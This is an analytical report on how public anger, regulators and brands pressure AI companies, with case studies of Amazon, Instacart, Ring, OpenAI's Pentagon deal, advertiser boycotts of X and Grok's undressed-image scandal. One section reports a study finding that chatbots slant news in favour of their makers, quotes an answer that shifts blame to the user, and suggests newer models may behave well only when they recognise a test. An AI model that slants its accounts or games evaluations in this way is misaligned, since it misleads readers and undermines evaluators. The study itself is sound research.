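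Shared blame also protects companies. A fake video may involve one company's image generator, another's voice software, a social network and an anonymous criminal, and each company can blame the others. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named company that had provided or deployed the system in 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious AI use in the incident databases. Campaigners cannot threaten a company that no one has identified. In other cases the company is known but the victims are dispersed. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 41 percent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53 percent of those that harmed groups, and 78 percent of those that harmed society as a whole.

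### Rare disasters and a shared reputation

Reputation is weakest as a restraint on accidents that have not happened yet. A developer worth $20 billion might run a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would cost the world $200 billion. On average that is $200 million of harm a year. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. Spending $50 million a year to remove the danger would therefore benefit the world but lose the company's owners money. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because no court could make it pay for all the harm.

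A disaster would hurt the company's rivals too, as the toy recalls did. Trout argues that this encourages free-riding, in which a careless developer benefits from the reputation that careful ones work to protect. Competition adds to the temptation, because falling behind hurts a developer immediately.

Good intentions would not solve the problem, because when many well-meaning developers each decide alone whether a system is safe, one may get it wrong. Trout takes this idea, the unilateralist's curse, from philosophy. If each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 percent.

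Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry. In 2011 the Fukushima disaster led Japan to shut nearly all its reactors for several years and strengthened movements against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland. Both accidents hurt other nuclear companies that had made no mistake.

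After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police themselves. The institute inspects and grades plants and spreads good practice, relying mostly on pressure from other owners. The owners' mutual insurer adds financial pressure by covering only institute members and using the inspections in setting their premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

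The law backed this arrangement, however. Federal regulators could revoke a plant's licence, and when one owner's executives would not improve, the institute got them fired by passing damaging information to the regulators. Scholars cited by Trout believe that the arrangement lasts partly because the industry always fears stricter rules. American power companies also mostly served their own territories, so a plant that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival, whereas AI developers compete for the same users.

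A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed them to settle to protect the industry's reputation. The case ended abruptly, and the public learned less about how the accident had happened.

The nuclear industry set up its self-policing body too late to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, though plant owners had good reason to fear one. Trout sees the beginnings of a similar body in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, but thinks it has a long way to go. He wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. Each developer would then pay in advance for the risks it creates and have some influence over how its rivals behave.

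### What chatbots tell people about their makers

People can punish a company for these harms only if they hear about them, and many people now ask a chatbot to explain the news. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots play down bad news about the companies that made them. They selected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They worded the requests in 25 ways, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was.

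Because some models are positive about everything and some stories are worse than others, Finke and Casper compared how each company's models treated its own bad news with how they treated other companies' news, and with how other models treated the same stories. A partiality of 1 would mean that a company's models always gave the most favourable answers possible about their maker and the least favourable about everyone else.

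| Maker of the models | Partiality toward the maker |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

Chance could explain the last three figures but not the first four. On a scale from 1 to 5, xAI's models were about 0.6 points more favorable to xAI than they should have been, and OpenAI's were about 0.14 points more favorable to OpenAI.

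The most lopsided answers were blunter than these averages suggest. Finke and Casper gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical training posts, and asked how the user should respond. The answer included the line "Don't make this an OpenAI scandal" and moved responsibility from the company to its customer by suggesting that the user adopt a personal policy of checking what AI produces.

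The researchers cannot tell why this happens. A company might train its models to protect it, or might cause the behavior by accident, for example by training them on writing by its own staff. A model might also develop the habit on its own. Finke and Casper see some support for the first explanation in the published principles for Claude models, where Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about causing the company reputational harm. Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed in the same principles.

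At all four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. The bias may be fading, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

Finke and Casper measured the models' answers but not their effect on readers, so nobody knows whether the bias has changed anyone's mind about a company. A slant this small would be invisible in one conversation, and detecting it took thousands of answers. But each model repeats its slant to everyone who asks, including reporters, and most campaigns hurt a company through press coverage. The bias protects the companies that make the models, not an ordinary brand that pays to use one. If a retailer's chatbot causes a scandal, a reporter who researches it with a model from the same provider may get a slightly gentler account of the provider than of the retailer. Finke and Casper recommend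 that journalists doing such work use models from more than one company or use no models at all.

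## Where else have companies dropped an AI use after public anger?

Companies rarely publish what an AI scandal cost them, but several have dropped an AI use within weeks of an outcry, before any loss of customers could have appeared in their accounts. Amazon barred American police from part of its face recognition software in 2020. The grocery delivery company Instacart ended price experiments on its shoppers in 2025, and the doorbell maker Ring cancelled a link with a police supplier in 2026. OpenAI faced a much larger protest that year over its work for the American military, but it kept the work after rewriting part of the contract.

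Withdrawing an AI system counts for more than changing how the company talks about it. New contract wording is harder to classify, because it changes how a system is used only if it rules out something the customer would otherwise have done.

### Amazon's pause on police face recognition

Rekognition is an Amazon service that analyses images and video for other organisations. It can compare faces, so police could use it to try to identify a person caught on a security camera. A wrong match can lead them to arrest somebody innocent. Gizmodo Australia (2021) reports that Amazon employees had been calling on the company to stop, fearing that the software's documented biases would lead to more police violence against marginalised groups.

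On 10 June 2020, weeks after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd and protests spread around the world, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its facial-recognition software. Amazon employees had complained before the protests began, so public anger explains the timing better than any new finding about the software. Microsoft and IBM also halted police use that month, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which have no consumer business to lose, continued to supply police.

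The pause covered less than the blog post suggested. Archived copies of Amazon's terms of service show no mention of the pause on 24 June, and by 26 June they limited it to criminal investigations. The terms also let police use face comparison to find missing people. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely without explaining why. The ACLU (2021), an American civil liberties group, responded that police use was as much of a threat as it had been a year earlier.

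Outsiders who read the terms still cannot see what an agency does with the software. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI was planning to adapt it to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and video. Amazon replied that the pause had only ever covered face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, and that it was "false" to suggest the company had relaxed it. Amazon's account is plausible because customers need separate permissions for separate functions, so a customer who can search for guns cannot necessarily analyse faces. But the FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly which functions it could use, so the public could not check Amazon's account.

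### Instacart's price experiments

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software uses AI to test prices, and from 2023 it offered the tests to retailers on its platform. Two people ordering the same eggs from the same shop at the same moment could see different prices. Quartz reports that Instacart said ten retailers were involved.

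A shopper could not have discovered this alone, because each shopper saw only one price. The product-testing magazine Consumer Reports, the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the news outlet More Perfect Union found it by getting many people to shop at once. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five experiments in September 2025 with 437 volunteers, who put the same products from the same store in their carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Any difference therefore had to come from the way Instacart's platform assigned prices.

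Some shoppers saw prices up to 23 percent higher than others did, according to The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism*. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) gives the example of eggs that ranged from $3.99 to $4.79 at one store. The campaigners calculated that the practice could cost a family as much as $1,200 a year, though shoppers who saw the lower prices lost nothing.

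Instacart ended the tests 13 days after the findings came out:

- On 9 December 2025 the three organisations published their findings, and Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill against using personal data to set individual prices.
- On 17 December Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Instacart's pricing tool. Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart’s controversial AI pricing tool* put the fall in Instacart's shares at about 10 percent in after-hours trading.
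- On 18 December Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers in an unrelated FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions.
- On 22 December it announced that it was ending all price tests on individual items, with immediate effect.

Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the investigation with the reversal. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) cites both the backlash and the government inquiry, which is fairer. The publicity came first and prompted the inquiry, but Instacart acted five days after investors learned that a regulator was involved. These dates don't show whether customer anger alone would have been enough to end the tests.

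Instacart denied that the price tests had ever used personal data or responded to demand, but conceded that they had "missed the mark for some customers". It promised that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, though retailers may still charge different prices at different branches. Instacart also told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could keep testing promotions and discounts on its customers. So two families may both see eggs at $4.79 while one gets an 80-cent discount and pays $3.99.

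The promise about prices is unusually easy to check. Any group of friends can open the app together and compare what they see, and the three organisations could repeat their experiment at any time. Discounts are harder to check, because shops have many ordinary reasons to give them to only some customers.

Officials kept up the pressure after the tests ended. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its pricing arrangements with 14 retailers and brands, and said it had buried the notices that a new state law requires when a company uses personal data to set prices. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart, Target and Uber, to explain how they set prices. James (2026) stresses in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders are for a market study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.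 The food delivery company DoorDash, which also received an order, plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. Antitrust specialists expect close scrutiny of the deal, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*. Instacart's promise does not bind other companies, and a new owner could revise it.

### Ring's advertisement and the police

Ring, a doorbell camera company owned by Amazon, advertised a feature called Search Party during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, which nearly 125 million people watched. Search Party uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from cameras around the neighbourhood. Many viewers realised that the same network could also find a person.

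The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Ring's surveillance was open to abuse, and Senator Edward Markey wrote to Amazon, Ring's owner. Critics also objected to Ring's October 2025 announcement that it would work with Flock Safety, whose cameras read car number plates and alert police when a vehicle is on a list. Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety* explains that the partnership would have let police ask Ring owners for footage. Some customers urged others to return their doorbells, fearing that the footage would reach immigration agents, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*.

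On 12 February, four days after the game, Ring and Flock cancelled the partnership. The plan had been public for about four months and had not changed, but by then more people knew that Ring's cameras could work together.

The companies gave a different reason, saying the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) pointed out that their statement did not mention the advertisement. The project had not launched after four months, so it may well have been in trouble. But Ring could have delayed it quietly, and instead ended it publicly in the worst week for its reputation. Pressure probably decided the timing, whatever the state of the project.

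Ring kept Search Party, the feature people had seen, which was already running. DW, the German broadcaster, noted that the company's statement did not mention it. The partnership Ring cancelled with Flock was separate and had never gone live, so Ring had sent Flock no customer's video and customers lost nothing when it ended. In that respect the case resembles Mattel's delayed product with OpenAI. Ring also kept Community Requests, its own system for police requests.

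Senator Markey's office (2026) called the cancellation an important step and credited his years of oversight and the backlash. He had also written to Ring several times asking it to stop putting face recognition in its doorbells, and the cancellation did not meet that demand.

Flock may have suffered more than Ring. Fortune (2026) reported in March that cities had suspended or ended contracts with Flock, although the advertisement had shown none of its technology. Few people knew of Flock until its link to a household brand made it famous. Its customers are public bodies that answer to voters and, like the universities that stopped buying paper from Boise Cascade, can cancel a contract.

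### The boycott of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Hours later OpenAI agreed to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day OpenAI itself published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which included a contract extract allowing the military to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

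Euronews (2026) quotes the QuitGPT campaign's charge that OpenAI had put everyone at risk "for the sake of his company's profits", referring to its chief executive, Sam Altman. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of supporters at more than 1.5 million. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* later put it at 2.5 million.

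The campaign reached its total of 2.5 million by adding up pledges on its website, shares on social media and app data, so it could have counted some people more than once and included people who pledged but never left. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The app data is firmer evidence. Lee shows that from 28 February to 3 March, Americans deleted ChatGPT about three times as often per day as they had in the previous 30 days, so the protest lasted more than one day.

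OpenAI responded within three days of signing its deal with the Pentagon, announcing extra wording on 2 March. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman had admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Axios noted that nobody had yet formally signed the new wording.

The first version forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new one says the military must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also covers personal data the government buys, which matters because an agency can often buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These changes add real limits if the Pentagon would otherwise have used the system in these ways.

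Critics doubted that the wording would hold. "Intentionally" may leave room for surveillance that an agency calls accidental, and the clause applies only "consistent with applicable laws". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that American governments have for decades stretched what counts as legal to cover sweeping surveillance. OpenAI had already answered part of this, saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, that its staff and filters would monitor how the military used the models, and that the models could not be used inside an autonomous weapon because they would run only in the cloud.

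The public cannot check any of these assurances, because neither side has released the full contract. The government released some of the papers only after the news site The Intercept sued it under freedom of information law. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected that language in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and the correct version had not been released when the article came out in September. The government has blacked out the matching passage in the agreement of 27 February. The Intercept has a stake in the story because it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawyer's change of account is still awkward for the Pentagon.

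OpenAI's military work has grown since the boycott. A version of ChatGPT for unclassified work went live on 31 August (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and 3 million military and civilian staff can use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

### Did the boycott cost OpenAI anything?

ChatGPT had almost a billion weekly users in July 2026, more than when the boycott began. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. Now Finance's *AI丨ChatGPT周活躍用戶將突破10億* (2026) attributes the delay to the rise of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude and to the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025. The boycott may have helped Claude a little, but much of ChatGPT's slowdown came before it.

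OpenAI's finances did look weak in December, but the QuitGPT boycott was not the cause. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that annualised revenue, which scales up recent income to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November. It had barely moved in two months and was 20 percent below the company's hopes. But revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, after the boycott, and insiders blamed the stall on the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, gives the same cause. The stall also came nine months after the Pentagon deal, too late to be a reaction to it.

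The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which the new deal expanded, was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company with so little to lose by conceding should have given in to a campaign this loud. But the model leaves out governments, and the US government could do OpenAI far more damage than the boycotters could. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Trump administration labelled it a supply-chain risk and moved to ban it from government use. A federal judge overturned the designation in August. OpenAI could see how the government treated its rival while deciding how to respond to its own critics. Most of the soy traders also sided with the government when a state put their tax breaks at risk.

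### Brands that promise no AI-generated people

Some consumer brands have limited their use of AI without any scandal of their own. TMTPost's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* ("From L'Oréal to Unilever"), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes such promises up to June 2026. L'Oréal bars lifelike AI-generated faces, skin and bodies from its public communications. Unilever promises not to use AI-generated faces or skin to show what its products do, and its soap brand Dove promises never to use AI to alter images of women. In October 2025 the American underwear and clothing brand Aerie promised no AI and no retouching, in a post that drew more than 44,000 likes.

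These companies were reacting to a general dislike of AI in advertising, so nobody had to expose them. TMTPost cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 53 percent of consumers lacked basic trust in AI-generated content. It also cites a study in the Journal of Business Research, which found that people spoke less well of a brand and were less willing to buy once they recognised its marketing as AI-made. The brands therefore have a reason to avoid being caught using AI, which is weaker than a reason to avoid using it.

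Existing law gives cosmetics companies another reason to avoid AI images. An AI-generated picture of perfect skin cannot show what a cream did, so a company that uses one to demonstrate the cream risks a false advertising claim. The promises also cost these brands little because they already hire models, and Aerie has marketed itself on unretouched photographs for more than a decade.

The promises still allow many uses of AI. L'Oréal's rule does not cover indirect work such as layout or colour correction. According to Jasper, which sells AI marketing tools, 91 percent of marketing teams worldwide now use AI regularly. Some anti-AI advertising makes no promise. Polaroid's billboards said that AI cannot generate "sand between your toes", a slogan that suits a seller of instant cameras but does not limit what Polaroid does.

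Customers cannot verify a company's promise not to use AI images just by looking at its pictures, and AI images are becoming harder to spot as they improve. Lego published footage of the filming of its 2026 World Cup advertisement, which starred Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, to support its claim that it had used no AI. Photographers, models and editors could also reveal a broken promise.

Aerie's comparable-store sales rose 18 percent in the fourth quarter of its 2025 financial year, and TMTPost partly credits the brand's stance on AI. Aerie made its AI pledge shortly before that quarter, so the timing is consistent with that explanation, but a good season, new products or the brand's older reputation for realism could also have caused the rise. To isolate the pledge's effect, one would have to compare Aerie's sales over the same months with those of similar brands that made no such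 pledge.

### The cases against the four tests

| Case | Did a practice change? | Could outsiders check it? | Did the change last? | Did competitors follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and police face recognition | Yes, but only for face comparison in criminal investigations | Partly. The terms are public, the use is not | Yes, by Amazon's account, at least until 2024 | Microsoft and IBM did, specialist suppliers did not |
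| Instacart price tests | Yes. It ended tests on item prices but kept tests on discounts | Yes, for prices. Shoppers can compare screens | No reported return, but officials are still asking about its pricing | No sign of it |
| Ring and Flock | A plan ended. Search Party stayed | Only that the link has not appeared | No reported return | Some cities dropped Flock, but they are customers, not competitors |
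| ChatGPT and the Pentagon | Contract wording changed and the work expanded | No. The full contract is secret | Unknown for the wording | No. Google and xAI also supply the military |
| No AI-generated people in advertising | Partly. Some brands already used real models | Rarely, without footage or a leak | Too early to say | Several brands, with different rules |

Instacart is the clearest case of a company changing its practice. It had run the tests for more than two years, so they were not already failing, and it ended them less than two weeks after the public learned of them. Customers can see the change on their phones. Ring's decision is the hardest to attribute to public anger, because its project was unfinished and may have had commercial problems that outsiders could not see.

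Amazon, Instacart and Ring each gave up something small and kept something similar. Instacart ended tests that involved ten retailers but kept its discount tests. Ring cancelled a link that did not yet exist but kept Search Party. Amazon stopped one use of one function but kept face comparison for missing people. Campaigners who want the companies to drop the rest have to start again, with less public attention.

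Each company reacted to an event that many people noticed in the same week. Amazon's employees had complained for some time before the protests of 2020, and Ring's deal had been public since the autumn, but neither company acted until the wider public was angry. A company that expects the anger to pass has a good reason to offer one quick concession. Ring responded in four days and OpenAI in three, though OpenAI changed only wording.

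Politicians or regulators also took an interest in each of the three reversals, so no company in this group gave up an AI use under pressure from customers alone. Senator Markey wrote to Ring's owner, and the FTC opened an inquiry into Instacart. Amazon paused its face recognition software while calling for stronger government rules on the technology.

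## Can brands make the companies that build AI change?

Instacart could end its price tests at once because it owned the software that ran them. Most consumer brands rent their AI, so a brand that wants a safer model has to persuade the company that built it. Clothing brands also had to get their factories to change, but they had much more leverage. Nike had hundreds of suppliers, and a factory that lost Nike's orders could close. A brand that rents AI chooses among a few model providers, most of them larger than itself, and none would close if the brand left.

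### Three sellers and thousands of buyers

The most widely quoted estimates of providers' market shares come from investment firms. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated each provider's share of businesses' AI use in mid-2025. Another firm, a16z, asked 100 chief information officers at very large companies about their spending, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives the shares the officers expected for 2026.

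| Provider | Share of use, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Share of spending expected for 2026 (a16z) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 53% |
| Anthropic | 32% | 18% |
| Google | 20% | 18% |
| These three together | 77% | 89% |

Each survey put a company that its sponsor had invested in at the top. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, as Dataconomy's *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (2025) points out, and a16z owns shares in OpenAI. Use and spending can also differ without any bias, since a company may send many cheap requests to one model and a few expensive ones to another. The 2026 figures are customers' forecasts, not measurements. But the surveys all show three companies with more than three-quarters of the market between them.

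Home Depot bought enough lumber to change how other companies logged. A retailer that pays OpenAI $5 million a year doesn't have that influence, because OpenAI was earning $50 billion a year in November 2026, or more than $5 million an hour.

Buyers have power as a group. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI had half the business market at the end of 2023 and a quarter by mid-2025. Many large companies already use models from more than one provider, which makes it easier to drop one.

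It is less clear whether companies switch AI providers over safety. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46 percent of companies that changed models gave security and safety as a reason, compared with 44 percent for price and 42 percent for performance. But the question combined safety with security, so some of these companies may have been worried about their own trade secrets rather than harm to the public. Dataconomy attributes Anthropic's rise in 2025 to how well its models wrote code.

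### Would a free model give brands more power?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a brand an alternative to its current AI provider. The furniture chain could run one on rented computers, keep its customers' conversations to itself and refuse any update it hadn't tested. That option would give its current provider a reason to keep prices down. In Menlo's mid-2025 figures, the best-known open-weight families, Meta's Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, together had 10 percent of business use, though that share may well have changed since.

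But downloading a model gives the chain no influence over the company that built it. That company usually gets no money from the chain, so it loses no revenue if the chain stops using the model. The chain also has to do work that a provider would otherwise do, such as filtering dangerous answers.

Open-weight models also make it easier for companies to avoid a provider's restrictions. OpenAI could stop FoloToy's bear from talking because the bear depended on OpenAI's servers, but nobody can remotely switch off a copy of a model that a toy company runs itself. Running its own model gives a careful brand more control over its AI, but it also means fewer people can stop a careless brand.

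### What a brand can get in a contract

A brand can ask an AI provider for the same kinds of promises that clothing companies demand from factories. The table compares those requests with the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025.

| What the brand might want | What the standard terms offered |
|---|---|
| Limits on data use | No training on business customers' content by default |
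| Testing | Published results of the provider's own tests, but no promise that answers are accurate |
| Notice of incidents | Notice of breaches of personal data, but not of harmful answers given to other customers |
| Audit rights | Mainly outside auditors' reports on data security |
| Indemnity, meaning the provider pays if someone sues the brand | Cover for copyright and similar claims, with exceptions |

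Suppose the furniture chain's chatbot tells a shopper to fix a bookcase to the wall with picture nails, and the bookcase falls on a child. The indemnity would not cover the family's claim against the chain, because the claim has nothing to do with copyright. The terms also limit what either provider owes a customer to roughly a year's fees. If the chain pays $200,000 a year and a court orders it to pay the family $3 million, it could recover at most about $200,000 from the provider, and probably nothing.

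Other vendors offer similar terms. TermScout, a company that compares contracts, found in 2025 that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability, while only 17 percent promised that their products complied with regulations.

Brands have been most successful at winning contract terms that protect themselves. Nearly every business customer wanted to keep its data out of training, and providers satisfied them all with one promise that cost little to make. Few buyers have insisted on an audit of how a model treats vulnerable users, which would protect people outside the contract. Very large customers can negotiate private terms that may be better, but outsiders can't see them.

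A small chatbot company that depends on the chain's business could agree to test the chatbot on questions about furniture and wall fixings before each update. But if it rents the underlying model, it could not guarantee how that model will behave.

### The provider's rules for the brand

Clothing brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers, but in AI the supplier usually sets the rules for its customers. A provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and the provider can cut off a customer that breaks it.

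These policies can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and insurance unless a person reviewed them. If a company used Claude to give the public legal or financial advice, Anthropic required it to have a qualified professional check the advice and to disclose that AI was involved. Such rules could help a job applicant rejected by software, who has almost no power as a consumer.

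An AI provider's usage policy is hard to enforce. The provider can see the text that a customer sends to the model, but not whether a manager reads the result before rejecting an applicant. It also earns money from the customer, so it has little reason to look closely until a scandal connects its name to the misuse. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after a report made that kind of connection. No brand has comparable power over OpenAI, which can also rewrite its policy without asking its customers.

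### The advertisers who left X

A social network depends on its advertisers much more than a model provider depends on any retailer. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, reinstated suspended accounts and relaxed moderation. Advertisers left because they did not want their brands to appear beside hate speech and other objectionable content. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* lists Twitch, Shell, Nestlé and Lego among those that withdrew. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Kantar, cited by PPC Land, only 4 percent of marketers thought X was safe for their brands.

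X's advertising revenue fell from about $4.5 billion in 2022 to $2.2 billion in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*. X still did not bring back its old rules, and in August 2024 it sued former advertisers for boycotting it. Musk controlled the company and could accept losses that the shareholders of a listed company might have refused.

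Some advertisers came back anyway. X's revenue rose to about $2.6 billion in 2024 and $2.9 billion in 2025, still some 35 percent below its level before Musk's takeover. X's advertising chief said that nearly all of its top 100 advertisers were "back", but a company that used to spend $10 million and now spends $50,000 would count as back. Digiday reports in *X claims an ad comeback, reality proves out a different thesis* that it could not get a list of names or any spending figures, and The Next Web reports that the largest brands have mostly stayed away.

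### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Musk merged with X in 2025. In late December 2025 users began asking it to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children, including a 14-year-old actress, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. It generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to The New York Times (2026). *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day.

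Advertisers did almost nothing in public. On 12 January Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids* found 37 major companies still advertising on X, including Amazon, Google, Apple, Chipotle and the National Football League. Popular Information asked each of them whether the images worried them, and none would comment.

Governments were quicker, mostly outside the United States. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on 19 January that the tool was still running in the United States with limited government intervention. California's attorney general, however, had begun investigating xAI on 14 January, according to *Market News*, a digest of privacy reporting.

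Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, in a letter published by Sen. Ron Wyden's office. Neither company did, but Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok, according to a letter it sent to the senators that The Next Web later reported on in *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected xAI's first fix as insufficient and accepted the second.

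X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 January, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week it said that even paying users could no longer get pictures of real people in revealing clothing from Grok's account on X.

The changes worked in part. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, citing WIRED, reported that explicit videos and deepfakes of famous women were still appearing. Researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and Reddit users were complaining about the tighter moderation. The complaints are decent evidence that something changed, since those users had no reason to make xAI look good.

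Apple, the regulators and the press all acted within a few weeks, so nobody can say exactly which of them made X act. The advertisers deserve little of the credit. Apple is a consumer brand, and it made the builder of an AI system change what the system does. But its power came from controlling how people install apps on an iPhone, which a furniture chain or a cereal maker can't do. Apple also kept its threat secret, while its own advertisements ran on X that month.

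### Leaving alone and leaving together

The 37 companies may have stayed because X offered low prices and a large audience for news. They also had reason to fear a lawsuit. The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* describes brands facing "weaponised political pressure" to spend money on X.

American antitrust law lets a company stop buying from another for almost any reason, as long as it decides alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. X argued that its advertisers had made such an agreement through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) had set up GARM in 2019 to write common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. X's suit named the federation and more than a dozen companies,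 including Mars, CVS Health and Nestlé.

GARM closed the month the suit began, and the federation said the case had drained its finances. Nineteen months later, in March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit. To win, X had to show "antitrust injury", meaning harm from weaker competition and not merely from lost business. Boyle found only that X's "customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", in a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended the food company Tyson.

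The Next Web read the ruling as a finding that the advertisers had decided independently. The quoted words suggest something narrower, that even a collective choice by customers had not caused X the kind of harm its claims required. This matters to brands considering a joint stand against an AI provider, because a higher court may disagree about the harm. X has asked the Fifth Circuit appeals court to revive its claims against ten advertisers, calling their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026). In August the US Justice Department took X's side (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). In November the brands told the court that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

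The federation settled with X in July, even though X had lost in court. The federation promised never to revive GARM, the body X had objected to, or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission has restricted the agencies that buy advertising space for brands. When Omnicom bought Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC (2025) approved the deal on condition that Omnicom would not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Omnicom may still do so if a client expressly and individually instructs it to. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted similar orders in April 2026 without admitting liability, and Havas followed in June. The six largest agencies are now all under such orders.

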